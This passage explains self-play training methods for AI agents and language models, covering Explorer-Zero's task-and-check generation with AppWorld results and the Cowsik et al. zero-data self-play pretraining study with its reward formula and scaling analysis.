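*Explorer-Zero* (October 2026) uses this to create both tasks and their checks. One of its test environments is AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps that an agent controls through code. The proposer explores the apps, chooses a task and carries it out. The system saves the final state and any intermediate states that the proposer marks as subtasks. The solver then starts from the same initial state, with only a description of the task.

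Suppose the proposer finds an unpaid grocery bill in an expense-sharing app, pays it through a payment app, ticks it off a to-do list, and marks all three as subtasks. A solver that ends in the same state gets a reward of 1. If it finds and pays the bill but doesn't tick it off the list, it gets 2/3. The solver gets partial credit only for subtasks it has completed. In Yang's experiments with program verification, partial credit was given for well-formed answers, and it made the results worse.

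The proposer's actions show that the intended result is possible, which is hard to tell from a description of the environment. But the task description may not ask for the result recorded in the saved state. If the proposer pays $30 and describes the task as "send my flatmate some money", a solver that sends $20 has followed the instructions and still fails. A filter checks that the proposer used every app or object named in the description, but it wouldn't catch this mistake.

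The table shows the share of AppWorld tasks that a model with 30 billion parameters completed, according to the benchmark's own tests.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| none | 25.2% |
| *R-Zero* | 47.3% |
| Self-Challenging Agents | 51.9% |
| *Explorer-Zero* | 59.7% |
| reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | 62.7% |
| *Explorer-Zero*, then human-written tasks | 69.2% |

Self-Challenging Agents relies on programs written by an untrained proposer to check whether the solver succeeded. The researchers adapted R-Zero to treat the final state that most of the solver's attempts reached as correct. All three self-play methods let the solver act in the real environment, but they use different tests of success.

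With only the saved final state and no subtasks, Explorer-Zero completed 45.8% of the AppWorld tasks, slightly fewer than R-Zero, which relies on voting. In ScienceWorld, a text-based science environment, both completed about 25%, and adding subtasks raised Explorer-Zero to 43%. Most of its advantage over R-Zero in these two environments therefore seems to come from partial credit for subtasks, which also depends on saved states. In ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, R-Zero completed 24% of the tasks and the full version of Explorer-Zero completed 85%.

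Explorer-Zero removes the need for people to write tasks, which took five months for AppWorld. But people still had to build the apps, fill them with data and write the code that resets them.

### What a model can learn from generated programs alone

One experiment seems to contradict the claim that self-play needs outside information. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two small networks from random weights without any natural data. The solver, which they call a learner, still got better at predicting natural text, images, music and speech.

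The proposer writes programs in a very simple language in which every string of instructions runs. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the learner trains to predict the next byte. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding sequences that were hard to predict, but a program can make its output arbitrarily hard by inserting random bytes. They chose this reward instead:

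$$r_i = \left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(y_i; \theta_e),\; P_e \odot (\theta_{\lfloor e/2 \rfloor} - \theta_e) \right\rangle\right|$$

Here $\theta_e$ is the learner's weights in round $e$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is its prediction error on the sequence $y_i$. The gradient is the direction of weight change that would affect this error most. The reward is high when that direction lines up with how the weights have changed since the midpoint of training so far. $P_e$ scales each weight according to the optimizer's step size. The reward should be low for random bytes because they don't push the weights in any consistent direction. It is also low for a sequence the learner already predicts well, because the gradient is close to zero.

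The proposer found programs for the powers of three by round 256 and for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, with numbers wrapping around after 255. Cowsik and colleagues found neither sequence in a random sample of 164 million programs. Training on random programs also improved the learner's predictions of natural data much more slowly than self-play did. Sequences from hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play for text and computer code, but worse for images, music and speech.

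To explain these results, Cowsik and colleagues divide what a model can learn from data into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \frac{c_1}{S^{\gamma}} + \frac{c_2}{F^{\beta}} + \frac{c_3}{N^{\alpha}} + E$$

$S$ is the amount of universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, which appears in many kinds of data. $F$ is the amount of contingent information, meaning facts specific to the world that produced the data. $N$ is the model's size, and $E$ is the part of the prediction error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. Self-play can increase $S$, but $F$ stays fixed, so the $F$ term never shrinks.

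For example, a character's name in a novel usually appears again. When it does, a model that has learned from programs to copy earlier sequences can predict the rest of the name from its first few letters. It can't complete "The capital of Australia is" unless the answer appears earlier in the text. The learner became good at using context. Given enough examples in its input, it reversed new strings with nearly 100% accuracy, without any change to its weights.

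As computing increased, the error on most kinds of natural data fell about as quickly as it does in ordinary training, or somewhat faster. But this compares only how fast each model's error approaches its own limit, and the formula gives a higher limit for a model that never sees natural data. The models also had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend continues at larger sizes. The researchers used prediction errors on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so "zero data" needs a small qualification.

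They also tested whether self-play helps once natural data is available. A model that started from self-play needed 421 million tokens of image data before it stopped improving, compared with 588 million for one that started from random weights. For audio, the figures were 320 million and 496 million. These figures don't include the computing used for self-play, and the difference in prediction error had narrowed considerably by the end of training.
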